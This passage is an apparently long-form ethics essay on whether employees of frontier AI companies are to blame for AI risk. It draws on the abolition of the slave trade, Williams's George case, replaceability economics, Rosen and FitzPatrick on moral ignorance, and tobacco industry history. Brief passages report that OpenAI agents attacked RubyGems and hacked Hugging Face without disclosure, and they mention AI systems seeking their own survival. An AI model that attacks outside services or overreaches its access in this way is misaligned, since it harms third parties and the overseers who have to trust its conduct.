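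Parliament took another eighteen years to abolish the trade. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* estimates how many captives left Africa under each flag in each 25-year period. Abolition came partway through one of these periods, so the table compares the periods before and after that one.

| Flag | 1776–1800 | 1826–1850 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 748,612 | 0 | −748,612 |
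| France | 433,061 | 68,074 | −364,987 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 673,167 | 1,299,969 | +626,802 |
| Spain and Uruguay | 6,415 | 400,728 | +394,313 |
| Netherlands, United States, Denmark and the Baltic | 147,415 | 2,207 | −145,208 |
| All flags | 2,008,670 | 1,770,978 | −237,692 |

Wilberforce was right about France, but mainly because revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had destroyed the largest French market for slaves, and less because the French followed Britain's example. He was wrong if he hoped the trade as a whole would shrink quickly. Britain had carried 37% of the captives in the earlier period, but the total fell by only 12%, because ships from Portugal, Brazil and Spain carried about a million more people than before.

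The figures in the table don't give a replacement rate, because they don't show what would have happened if Britain had stayed in the trade. Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders added 136% of what Britain gave up, or 68% if we subtract the decline under the other flags. But Brazilian and Cuban planters wanted more slaves as their sugar and coffee estates grew, so the trade to those countries would probably have grown anyway, with British ships competing for the business.

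Britain's withdrawal also allowed it to press other countries to stop, though this took decades to have an effect. SlaveVoyages describes an 1826 Anglo-Brazilian treaty under which Brazilians who traded in slaves after March 1830 would be guilty of piracy. The trade to Brazil peaked in the late 1820s, shortly before the ban, and illegal voyages continued for another twenty years. Then Brazil began to enforce its own law, under pressure from the Royal Navy. After 1850 only about 226,000 more captives left Africa under any flag before the trade ended in the 1860s. Britain could hardly have led this campaign while its own merchants were the largest carriers. So people who said others would take over were largely right for forty years, but they were wrong to conclude that stopping would achieve nothing.

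### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams invented the best-known modern case of a replaceable worker in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), an essay against the view that the right act is always the one with the best overall results. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support him and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he is against such weapons. The older man replies that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

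If only results matter, George should obviously accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams thinks the answer should not be that easy. He argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do. George has also built his life around commitments that include his opposition to these weapons. If he must abandon that opposition whenever someone else's plans make doing so useful, his actions hardly express his own convictions.

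The future victims of the weapons might reply that they don't care about George's integrity. That objection is serious if the older chemist is right about who will take the job otherwise. But the older chemist doesn't say what the enthusiastic chemist will do if George accepts. If he makes fertiliser instead, George has kept a dangerous man out of the field, but if he joins another weapons laboratory, George has only added to the number of people designing weapons.

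Jonathan Glover also discusses weapons research in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He separates the claim that somebody else would do the job from the claim that one person's share is too small to matter. Glover judges acts mainly by their consequences, so he takes both claims seriously, but he thinks people overlook the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons work may encourage a colleague to do the same, while one who accepts it makes it seem more normal. Glover is more wary of a principle he finds in Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me. Followed strictly, it could require George to refuse the job however much harm this did to others.

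In "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014), William MacAskill argues that the good a person does in a job is the difference between what she achieves and what would have happened if she hadn't taken the job. A charity worker who narrowly beats another good candidate may add very little. A banker who gives away half his salary may add more, because the person he displaced would probably have kept the money. The same comparison makes the harm of the banker's work look smaller, since most of it would have happened anyway.

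MacAskill doesn't think this makes every job acceptable. He and Benjamin Todd later advised readers of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to avoid seriously harmful jobs in nearly all cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. People who weigh the benefits and harms of their own careers can easily get it wrong, usually in favour of the job they already want.

### Justification, excuse or neither

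Discounting what would have happened anyway is a sensible way to decide what to do, but a poor way to assign praise or blame. Suppose a lifeguard pulls a drowning child from the sea while a second lifeguard is two strokes behind her. The child would have lived either way, but the parents are still right to thank the first lifeguard. If the second lifeguard's presence doesn't cancel her credit, it is hard to see why someone else's readiness to do wrong should cancel a wrongdoer's blame.

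A justification also needs some reason in favour of the act, and replaceability doesn't supply one. It only weakens a reason against the act, that refusing would prevent harm. A hired killer may know that his client has another killer on standby, so the victim will die whatever he does. Accepting the job would still make him a murderer, and his only reason to accept would be the fee, since accepting wouldn't change the outcome either.

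However, an ordinary reason may be enough to justify a slight contribution. The cook at an AI company needs a wage, and if he left, the researchers would still be fed just as well. His replaceability is then a legitimate part of his justification. It carries less weight for Maya, because her work contributes much more directly to the danger. If there is a constraint against helping to gamble with everyone's lives, replaceability carries no weight, because the constraint still applies when other people are ready to break it.

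Replaceability is even less convincing as an excuse. A worker who could easily be replaced acts as freely, and knows as much, as one who could not. In one respect she has less excuse for staying, since she can leave without letting her colleagues down. Replaceability might still be relevant to judging her attitude, because someone who takes part only because refusing seems pointless cares more about the victims than someone who would take part regardless. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether each would stay if she learned that nobody could replace her, since a worker who would is not staying because she is replaceable.

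### Mice, money and other people's choices

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when someone else might do the harm anyway. In "Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes" (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered people money if they agreed to the killing of a laboratory mouse. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one member chose the money. A significantly larger share chose to kill in the groups. A second experiment, which replaced the mice with charitable donations, gave the same result, and the effect grew when participants repeated the task. People's beliefs about whether their choice would be decisive explained much of the difference.

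Someone in a group of eight makes a difference only if the other seven all refuse the money. If each of them is equally likely to take it or refuse it, the chance of that is 1 in 128. Taking the money then kills 8 × 1/128 mice on average, or one sixteenth of a mouse, compared with a whole mouse for a person deciding alone. A careful consequentialist could therefore refuse alone and accept in a group without becoming more callous. More surprisingly, some people in the groups still refused. They gave up money for a very small chance of saving the mice, perhaps because they didn't want to be among the people who had chosen to kill them.

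The outcome for the mice was still much worse. If each of the eight members decides by tossing a coin, the mice survive in only one group in 256. When one volunteer is enough to cause the harm, someone will nearly always volunteer. This fairly describes an AI race that any one company can keep going.

An earlier experiment by Falk and Szech, "Morals and Markets" (2013), helps show how much replaceability explains. When people decided alone, 46% were willing to let a mouse die for 10 euros. When a buyer and a seller bargained over a mouse's life, 72% of sellers were willing to accept that price or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76%. Most of the increase therefore appeared between two traders with no competitors, so it must be due to something about trading other than replaceability, such as sharing the guilt with a partner or concentrating on the price.

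Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested this excuse in "The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets" (2023). They compared situations in which another participant could take a selfish action if the first person declined with situations in which nobody else could. People were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead when no social norm clearly condemned the action, but a possible replacement made no difference when one did.

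Students playing for small sums face a very different choice from researchers deciding whether to give up a career, but the result fits how people talk about AI. Hardly anyone would defend working for a poisoner by saying that someone else would take the job, because people agree that poisoning is wrong. Since they disagree about whether frontier AI work is wrong, "someone else will" is more likely to persuade a researcher who is unsure.

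### How replaceable AI researchers are

The companies' behaviour suggests that they don't consider their best researchers replaceable. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. A researcher who accepts such an offer can hardly claim that the next applicant would have done the job equally well.

Pay isn't a reliable measure of how much someone speeds up the whole industry, though. A football club may pay a fortune for a striker partly so that he won't play for its rivals, and his transfer doesn't increase the number of goalscorers. Similarly, when Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, much of Meta's gain may be OpenAI's loss.

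The same reasoning applies when someone leaves. Suppose Anthropic fills Maya's place with an engineer from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind may then fill its own vacancy with someone from OpenAI. The chain ends when someone new enters the field or when a company leaves a post empty. Maya's departure reduces the number of engineers in the race only in the second case.

Economists can estimate how often that happens from the way employers and workers respond to pay. If one person leaves, pay rises slightly, which draws in some new workers and persuades employers to do without others. The share of the departure that the field never makes up is

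*D* / (*D* + *S*),

where *D* is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by 1%, and *S* is the percentage by which the supply of workers grows. For scarce researchers *S* should be low, because nobody can learn to train frontier models in a few weeks. If *D* is 1 and *S* is 0.25, the field permanently loses 0.8 of a researcher when one leaves. If *S* is 4, it loses only 0.2.

These invented values show how replacement changes the estimate for Maya. If the field loses 0.8 of an engineer, the 6,560 expected deaths fall to about 5,250, and if it loses 0.2, they fall to about 1,310. Even if the field replaced 99% of her work, about 66 expected deaths would remain. The estimate falls to zero only if her replacement is just as good, starts at once and leaves no gap anywhere else.

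Some individuals may matter far more than the average suggests. Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI wrote the 2018 paper that introduced GPT, when few people expected so much from training a model to predict text. Someone else would probably have found the same approach eventually, but even a six-month delay would be thousands of times longer than the 42 minutes Maya's departure might add. Hardly anyone can tell beforehand whether they will have as much influence as Radford, so ambitious young researchers should allow for the possibility that they will.

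Automation complicates this argument, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research. An engineer whose work an AI agent could soon do is easy to replace, but a researcher who is good at choosing problems may become harder to replace, since she can now direct hundreds of agents instead of three people. In the long run the companies may need neither of them. But someone who spends the year automating her own job can't defend the work by saying that a machine would have done it, because she helped make the machine able to do it.

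The people who can best claim to be replaceable are therefore mostly those who contributed little, such as cooks, cleaners and many junior engineers. The heads of research would need this defence most, but they have the weakest claim to it.

### Whether joining the race is a defection

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, defends the national version of the argument as applied to companies. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said that many people consider his job inherently unethical because they see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would prefer that everybody slowed down. On this view, racing is a defection, a selfish choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it.

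Karnofsky agrees that this would be a good reason to condemn racing, as it is a good reason to condemn littering. But he denies that it describes AI, because too many of the people involved don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. The table shows how such a rival might rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for the rival | In a prisoner's dilemma | If the rival dismisses the danger |
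|---|---|---|
| It races and the others slow down | Best | Best |
| Everyone slows down | Second | Third |
| Everyone races | Third | Second |
| It slows down and the others race | Worst | Worst |

A rival with the second set of preferences has no interest in a joint slowdown, so a company that races against it isn't undermining a deal that both sides want. Karnofsky compares this to fighting off tigers in the wilderness. He expects that if everybody who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from capabilities work, progress would slow only a little. He would welcome the slowdown, all else equal, but he thinks the overall effect of their staying away would be bad.

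Carlsmith answers a subtler version of the objection. Some decision theorists hold that you should follow the policy you would want everyone who reasons as you do to follow, because your choice is evidence of theirs. On that view, Anthropic should perhaps stop, since it wants everyone to stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors have said they will continue whatever Anthropic does, so it can't treat its own decision as a decision for them all. He doesn't think every appeal to rivals is respectable, and his bad example is someone who adds "I want to be part of the action".

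Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president and co-founder, which is a reason to check his argument carefully. Later events have weakened parts of it. A year after the interview, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Signing a letter is easy, but if they meant it, at least two of the leading companies have senior people whose preferences look more like those in the first column.

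Rivals who would never slow down voluntarily might still have to obey a law. Their existence is therefore as good a reason to demand enforceable limits as it is to race, and Carlsmith himself wants some form of restraint that binds everyone. We also don't know how fast such rivals would go alone. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one by January 2025. If a leading company stopped, it would no longer show its rivals what works. This is close to Wilberforce's point that the French would need British goods. His charge of double guilt may apply too, because a company that races gives its competitors a reason to do the same. The British were also watching the wrong rival, and American companies that justify their speed by pointing at China could be making the same mistake.

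Karnofsky's defence doesn't really depend on replaceability. If the careful people made no difference, their leaving would do no harm. He wants them to stay because he thinks their work inside the companies makes the outcome better.

### The man with one bullet

Critics of the race defence reply that a killer isn't excused just because someone else would have killed the victim. If two gangs are planning to murder Bob, neither may murder him first on the ground that it would do so more gently. Defenders answer that AI companies are imposing a risk, not trying to kill anyone, and that they may be lowering the risk people would otherwise face.

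Suppose a stranger is about to make Bob play Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver. A second man can take the stranger's place and use only one bullet. If there is no other way to help, Bob should want the second man to step in, because Bob's chance of dying falls from a third to a sixth. It would be strange to say the second man wrongs Bob by doing what Bob has every reason to ask for. So the critics go too far if they think it never matters that someone else would do the harm anyway.

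But Bob would want to know whether the second man had seen the stranger's gun, and why he hadn't called the police. If the man was charging a million dollars for his services, Bob would examine the answers more closely. He would be even angrier to learn that the stranger had brought his revolver only because he had heard the second man was bringing one.

AI companies can't yet answer the equivalent questions well. Nobody has shown that any particular company's presence in the race lowers the total risk, and each company has an obvious interest in believing that its own does. They can't all be right, because if the least careful company closed, its customers and staff would go to more careful ones, so its employees can't claim to be keeping worse people out. The defence also fails for rivals who would race regardless, since they are the people everyone else cites as a justification. It might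 succeed for a more careful company, but only if that company lowers the risk and does what it can to get the race stopped.

Even then, the company's defence doesn't automatically extend to Maya. She would have to show that making Anthropic's models more capable helps a careful company stay ahead, rather than just bringing the danger closer for everyone. But if she argues that her work is essential to keep worse people from winning, she has to give up her original plea that it makes no difference because someone else would do it.

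## What participants know and believe: tobacco and AI

Maya signed a letter about the danger of AI, so she can't say that she has never heard of it. Many employees would instead say in their defence that they don't expect AI to kill everyone and that, as far as they know, they are helping to build a useful product. If they have misjudged the danger, they are contributing to something terrible without realising it. Whether their ignorance excuses them depends on what they don't know and why they don't know it.

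### Ignorance of facts and ignorance of morality

If a nurse gives a patient a fatal injection from a vial that the manufacturer mislabelled, she isn't to blame for the death, because her ignorance isn't her fault. If the label was right and she didn't read it, her ignorance is culpable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* contrasts this with moral ignorance, in which a person knows what he is doing but not that it is wrong. It discusses the German policemen who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. A policeman who thought he was doing right would still have known that he was shooting children. Many people feel that this kind of ignorance is no excuse at all.

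Employees of AI companies can be ignorant about facts or about morality. An engineer who wrongly thinks the risk of extinction is one in a billion is mistaken about a fact. A colleague who thinks the risk is 10%, and that curing cancer makes it acceptable, may be right about the size of the risk but wrong that it is morally acceptable.

A third engineer would put the risk at 10% if anyone asked, but nobody does, and she spends her days thinking about software bugs. The encyclopedia describes a similar case from the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji. Tara knows it is wrong to get drunk, but isn't thinking about it when she drinks her third gin and tonic. Haji believes she may still be to blame. Neil Levy disagrees with views of this kind because he thinks people can't deliberately guide their behaviour by reasons they are unaware of at the time. Haji's view seems better here. The engineer needs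 only a moment to remember what she believes, and if being too busy to remember it excused her, anyone could get an excuse by staying busy.

### Rosen's slaveholder

Gideon Rosen thinks moral ignorance can excuse people just as factual ignorance can. In notes titled *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen, 1999), he imagines a lord in ancient Sumer who buys people captured in battle, forces them to work and separates their families. Everyone the lord knows accepts slavery, and Rosen thinks only a moral genius would have seen that it was wrong. If the lord has thought about right and wrong as carefully as anyone could expect of him, Rosen would not blame him.

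Rosen describes a walker called Ed who strays onto private land. If Ed ignored clear signs, he is to blame for trespassing, but if he looked out for signs and missed them, he isn't. Suppose somebody had slipped a map of the property lines into Ed's backpack without telling him. He could easily have found out where he was, but he had no reason to look in the backpack. Ed's blame therefore depends on what he had a duty to find out, which may be much less than he could have found out.

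Rosen later turned these thoughts into a general argument against blame. FitzPatrick (2008) sets out the argument in detail in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, and a shortened version follows.

1. A person is to blame for a wrong act either directly, or because he is to blame for something earlier that led to it.
2. He is directly to blame only if he knew, when he acted, that he had most reason not to do it.
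3. If he didn't know, he is to blame only if his ignorance was his own fault.
4. His ignorance was his own fault only if it goes back to an occasion when he knowingly failed to inform himself properly.
5. So all blame goes back to somebody acting against his own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia.
6. We can never be confident that anyone has really done this.
7. So we can never be confident that anyone is to blame.

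The conclusion applies to much more than ancient slavery. In his notes, Rosen imagines a woman who steals a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain with two children. She knows she has no right to it, but she thinks their interests hardly matter. Rosen counts this as ignorance too, since she is mistaken about how much other people matter. By the same reasoning, an executive who knew his product was killing people but thought his bonus mattered more might not be to blame either.

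FitzPatrick finds the sixth step the easiest to reject. He often knows he shouldn't be eating another bowl of ice cream while he is eating it, and people who feel guilty while doing something usually know they shouldn't be doing it. This evidence needs care when applied to AI, because a researcher who wants the race to slow down, as Maya does, may still sincerely think she should carry on until everyone slows down together.

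### Careless inquiry and indifference

FitzPatrick's more important reply is to the fourth step. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter sees nothing wrong with how he does business. He has heard plenty of objections but dismisses them as naive, and he has never refused to listen while believing that he should. On Rosen's account, he is blameless. FitzPatrick disagrees, arguing that it was reasonable to expect more of Potter, who had the ability and the opportunity to learn better but failed to do so out of arrogance and complacency.

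This reply does require Potter to know something, and as a businessman he knows not to rely on a single group of analysts who have a stake in the answer. He doesn't apply that standard to his own moral opinions. AI researchers know a more exact form of the same principle, because they don't judge a model by its score on the examples it was trained on. A researcher who decides whether his job is dangerous by asking colleagues who own the same shares breaks a rule he follows in his own work.

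FitzPatrick distinguishes Potter's carelessness from what Thomas Aquinas called affected ignorance, where someone avoids learning the truth to have an excuse. Even Rosen could blame a person for this, because the person knows he is avoiding the truth. Some philosophers suspect that affected ignorance is common. Michele Moody-Adams argues that people who profit from an accepted wrong have good reason not to look into it. FitzPatrick thinks she sees deliberate ignorance too often and sometimes confuses it with ordinary carelessness.

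Other critics of Rosen think morally ignorant people can be blameworthy even if they didn't fail to inquire. Elizabeth Harman (*Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, 2011) thinks that people who do wrong believing it is right can be to blame because they don't care enough about what makes it wrong. Matthew Talbert similarly bases blame on what an act expresses about its victims. Mason (2015) holds that a morally ignorant person can be blameworthy when the ignorance shows bad will, although an unfortunate upbringing can weaken the case for blame.

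These replies deal well with the woman who steals the taxi, but they give no grounds for blaming the nurse with the wrongly labelled vial, because she cares fully about her patient. Most of the disagreement about AI is over facts, so FitzPatrick's test is more useful for judging AI employees. It is also fair to them, because engineers at Anthropic have heard about the danger from their own chief executive, while the Sumerian lord had nobody to tell him that slavery was wrong.

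### What the tobacco companies knew

Tobacco is a good test of these ideas because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, so historians know a lot about who knew what.

In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have been heavy smokers. In 1953, American researchers produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on the animals' backs. That year Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

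The heads of the leading tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and turned to a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that they believed their products did not injure health. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research.

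In 1954, a tobacco executive who had read both sides carefully could have been unsure whether smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry's denial was not obviously a lie. Some able scientists still had doubts, including Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of his day, who suggested that the same genes might cause both smoking and cancer. Fisher was a keen pipe smoker and took consulting fees from the industry. Even in 1960, only about a third of American doctors agreed in a poll that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer.

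This defence soon became much weaker. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963, Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Yet in 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

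The US Department of Justice sued the tobacco industry in 1999. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction and second-hand smoke, and had marketed "light" cigarettes as healthier when they knew otherwise. They had also suppressed research and falsely denied marketing to teenagers and controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. She wrote that they sold cigarettes "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

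### Executives, scientists, factory workers and growers

The defendants were companies and two of their trade bodies, so the judgment doesn't settle which employees deserve blame. The executives had the weakest excuse. They could read their own scientists' reports, and they paid for much of the doubt they later claimed to share. If some did come to believe their own advertisements, they were like Potter.

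Company scientists knew the facts as well as anyone, and some tried to tell the public. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper on the finding and closed his laboratory in 1984. A colleague who had no part in writing the advertisements, but who knew about these results and kept helping to design cigarettes, couldn't claim ignorance.

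Tobacco factory workers in the 1950s knew little more about the dangers of smoking than other Americans. In a 1954 Gallup poll, only about four in ten Americans said that smoking caused lung cancer. Employers also reassured their workers and gave them free cigarettes. Many workers smoked them, which suggests that they had no inside knowledge of the danger. After 1966 every packet carried a health warning, so workers who stayed could no longer claim ignorance, though they could still argue that they had few other jobs to go to.

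Tobacco growers got conflicting messages from their government, which supported the price of their crop from the 1930s until 2004 while it warned people not to smoke. In 1955, a farmer in Kentucky might reasonably have thought that a crop the government supported couldn't be so bad. By 1985 this was no longer reasonable, although he may still have needed the income to pay the mortgage on his farm.

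In the tobacco industry, the people with the most power usually knew the most, and they kept what they knew from those below them. This gap in knowledge is smaller in AI. A recruiter at an AI company can read her employer's warnings online, while a woman packing cigarettes in 1955 had no legitimate way to read Teague's report.

### Companies that announce the danger

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, saying it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same month, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its own systems. The report also described a stronger model that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). It is hard to imagine Philip Morris making a comparable disclosure about its cigarettes in 1954.

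But AI companies are not completely open. In September 2026, Willison drew attention to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Nobody had disclosed the attack. Whether OpenAI had concealed it or failed to notice it, the public knew less about the company's agents than its announcements suggested.

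Tobacco companies were wrong both to sell a deadly product and to deceive people who were deciding whether to use it. AI leaders who speak frankly about the risk of human extinction are innocent of such deception. Their warnings also help governments and voters to act, as warnings from tobacco companies would have done.

But a warning makes a risk more acceptable mainly when the person who hears it can avoid the risk. A smoker who reads the packet can give up, at least in principle, but a farmer in Malawi who reads Hubinger's post can't opt out of superintelligence. Warning people about a risk they can't avoid is better than keeping quiet, but they would still want the risk reduced.

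Candour about the danger also takes away employees' excuse of ignorance. An employee whose chief executive has said publicly that the technology might kill everyone can disagree with him, but can't claim not to have been warned. So an honest company that knows about a danger is less to blame than a dishonest one that also knows, but more to blame than one that has looked carefully and found nothing. Honesty itself shouldn't be treated as the offence, because if we blamed only companies that admitted the danger, the others would soon learn to say nothing.

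### What researchers and staff believe

The best-known large survey of AI researchers is "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet about two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

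The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power for humanity, at 5%. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median answer was 10%. Taken literally, these figures are inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways it could cause such an outcome. Most of these researchers had probably never worked out an estimate before. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and they replied well before the incidents of 2026. Still, the survey is good evidence that the worry was not confined to a fringe.

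A smaller study, by Severin Field (2025), gives more evidence about why researchers disagree. Of 111 AI experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't prove that they were wrong, since astronomers can be right to reject astrology without studying it in depth. But few astronomers believe in astrology, whereas most of these AI experts thought catastrophic risks deserved concern. The least worried experts therefore have more reason to study these ideas than astronomers have to study astrology.

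Evidence about the companies' own staff is more anecdotal. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources in November. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These sources may be more worried than most of the companies' several thousand employees, since contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter.

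Other reports, however, also suggest that people inside AI companies worry about safety. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, the Anthropic researcher who found that senior staff were more worried, said developers had no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Jeremy Hadfield, a product manager at Anthropic, wrote in support of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter that the speed of development pressed companies to cut corners on safety.

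Only their less worried colleagues can plead ignorance, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

### What Drake Thomas conceded

In June 2025, a commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) called for people to stigmatise the AI industry's workers as evil. Drake Thomas, who does capabilities work at Anthropic, replied that most of them were somewhere between unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people trying their best. He thought that working at an AI company took less of a failure of character than working for a tobacco company, even though it could do far more harm. In most cases, he wrote, merely holding the job breaks no moral constraint, because employees don't expect the harm that their critics do.

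One critic answered that people are still responsible for consequences they didn't know about. If you work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam, you owe something to the people it robbed. The critic added that the law can hold a company liable for a faulty product even if it followed every safety procedure.

These examples show that people may have to put things right after an innocent mistake, as Williams's lorry driver may owe something to the parents of the child he killed. They don't show that he deserves blame, so they prove less than the critic wanted. But Thomas then conceded that it was very reasonable to accuse people at the major AI companies of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them. He objected only to calling them evil, as if they intended the harm.

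Another critic called Thomas's comparison with tobacco special pleading. The critic argued that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill 8 billion, and that clever people in the AI industry have mostly heard the arguments about this risk already. Thomas replied that comparing death tolls is a poor guide to the character of people who don't share the beliefs behind the comparison. He agreed that someone who did share them would show a worse failure of character by taking a typical job at an AI company than by working in tobacco. He also called it a stain on a person's character to ignore serious arguments that their work is dangerous, but thought that most people would do the same in that position.

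The critics had a good answer to this last point. Most people never have to decide whether to help build superintelligence, and those who seek that much power take on a greater duty to use it well. We can learn something about how bad a person is from how common their failing is, but little about how much care their job requires. Most people would probably make careless airline pilots, but we would still blame a pilot for carelessness.

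Thomas's defence of his colleagues also doesn't apply to Thomas himself. He said he works on capabilities at Anthropic because he thinks doing so there reduces the risk of extinction overall, but he put the chance that this is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25%. He thought capabilities work at other companies was probably quite bad for the world. So he knows his own work may do immense harm, and whether he can be blamed for it depends on whether his justification is sound.

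### Whose beliefs a constraint should refer to

The blogger TFD (2026) defends a view close to Thomas's in *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*. According to TFD, there may be a constraint against working for a company that is likely to cause great harm, but only people who believe the harm is likely can violate it. Similarly, a guest breaks the rules of the house by smashing a glass on purpose, but not by accidentally dropping one. TFD argues that a constraint that ignores what people believe and intend is just a form of consequentialism. On this view, critics who think someone has the facts wrong should say that, rather than accuse them of violating a constraint.

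One reader objected that "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is short, and would lose its force if we added exceptions for people's beliefs. TFD replied that nobody applies the rule so literally, because drivers knowingly accept a small chance of killing someone. Another reader argued that a rule exists to override people's judgment, so it must bind people with different beliefs.

Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), to which TFD was responding, helps explain the second objection. Alexander asks why nobody should assassinate an elected leader who is doing great harm. Part of his answer is that the would-be assassin may be wrong about the leader. A constraint that applied only to people who agreed it should apply would not protect against such mistakes.

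We can accept both points if we distinguish two kinds of mistake. The assassin is mistaken about whether his act will do good, but he knows that he is killing somebody. An engineer who thinks AI is harmless is mistaken about what kind of act he is performing, since he doesn't know that he is gambling with anyone's life. TFD is right that this second kind of mistake matters. Constraints are meant to guard against the first kind, which Thomas would be making if his work at Anthropic turned out to raise the risk.

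But TFD's version has the awkward result that a safety researcher who has studied the evidence for years and puts the risk at 10% may break the constraint by going to work, while a colleague who has never thought about the risk does not. For this reason, people who handle dangerous things often follow rules that don't depend on what they believe. Gun owners teach their children to treat every gun as loaded, including the ones they are sure are empty. Surgical teams count their sponges before they close a wound, even if everyone is certain that none is missing. A similar rule for AI would forbid people to help build very powerful systems without first seriously checking whether they are dangerous, and the colleague who never thought about the risk would break it by going to work.

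### Beliefs that suit the believer

Checking is harder for people who want a particular answer. In "Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining" (1995), Linda Babcock and three colleagues asked pairs of students to negotiate over a real lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. They also paid each student a bonus for accurately guessing what the judge had awarded. When students learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups read the same evidence, but students who already knew their side interpreted it in their own favour.

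Most AI employees read about the danger after taking the job, so they resemble the first group. An employee's beliefs before applying are therefore better evidence of an honest opinion than her beliefs once she owns shares.

People also avoid information that might cost them money. "Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room" (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, describes an experiment in which students could either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. Other students knew what they would get themselves, but had to click a button to see what the stranger would get. Clicking was free, but 44% didn't click. Among students in this second group whose options were the same as in the first version, nearly two thirds took the $6.

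A third experiment bears on the belief that rival AI companies are reckless. In "Conveniently Upset" (2015), Rafael Di Tella and colleagues found that people who could take more of a partner's money were more inclined to think the partner was corrupt, a belief that gave them a reason to take it. An employee who is sure that every competitor would behave worse than her own company should notice that her belief is also convenient.

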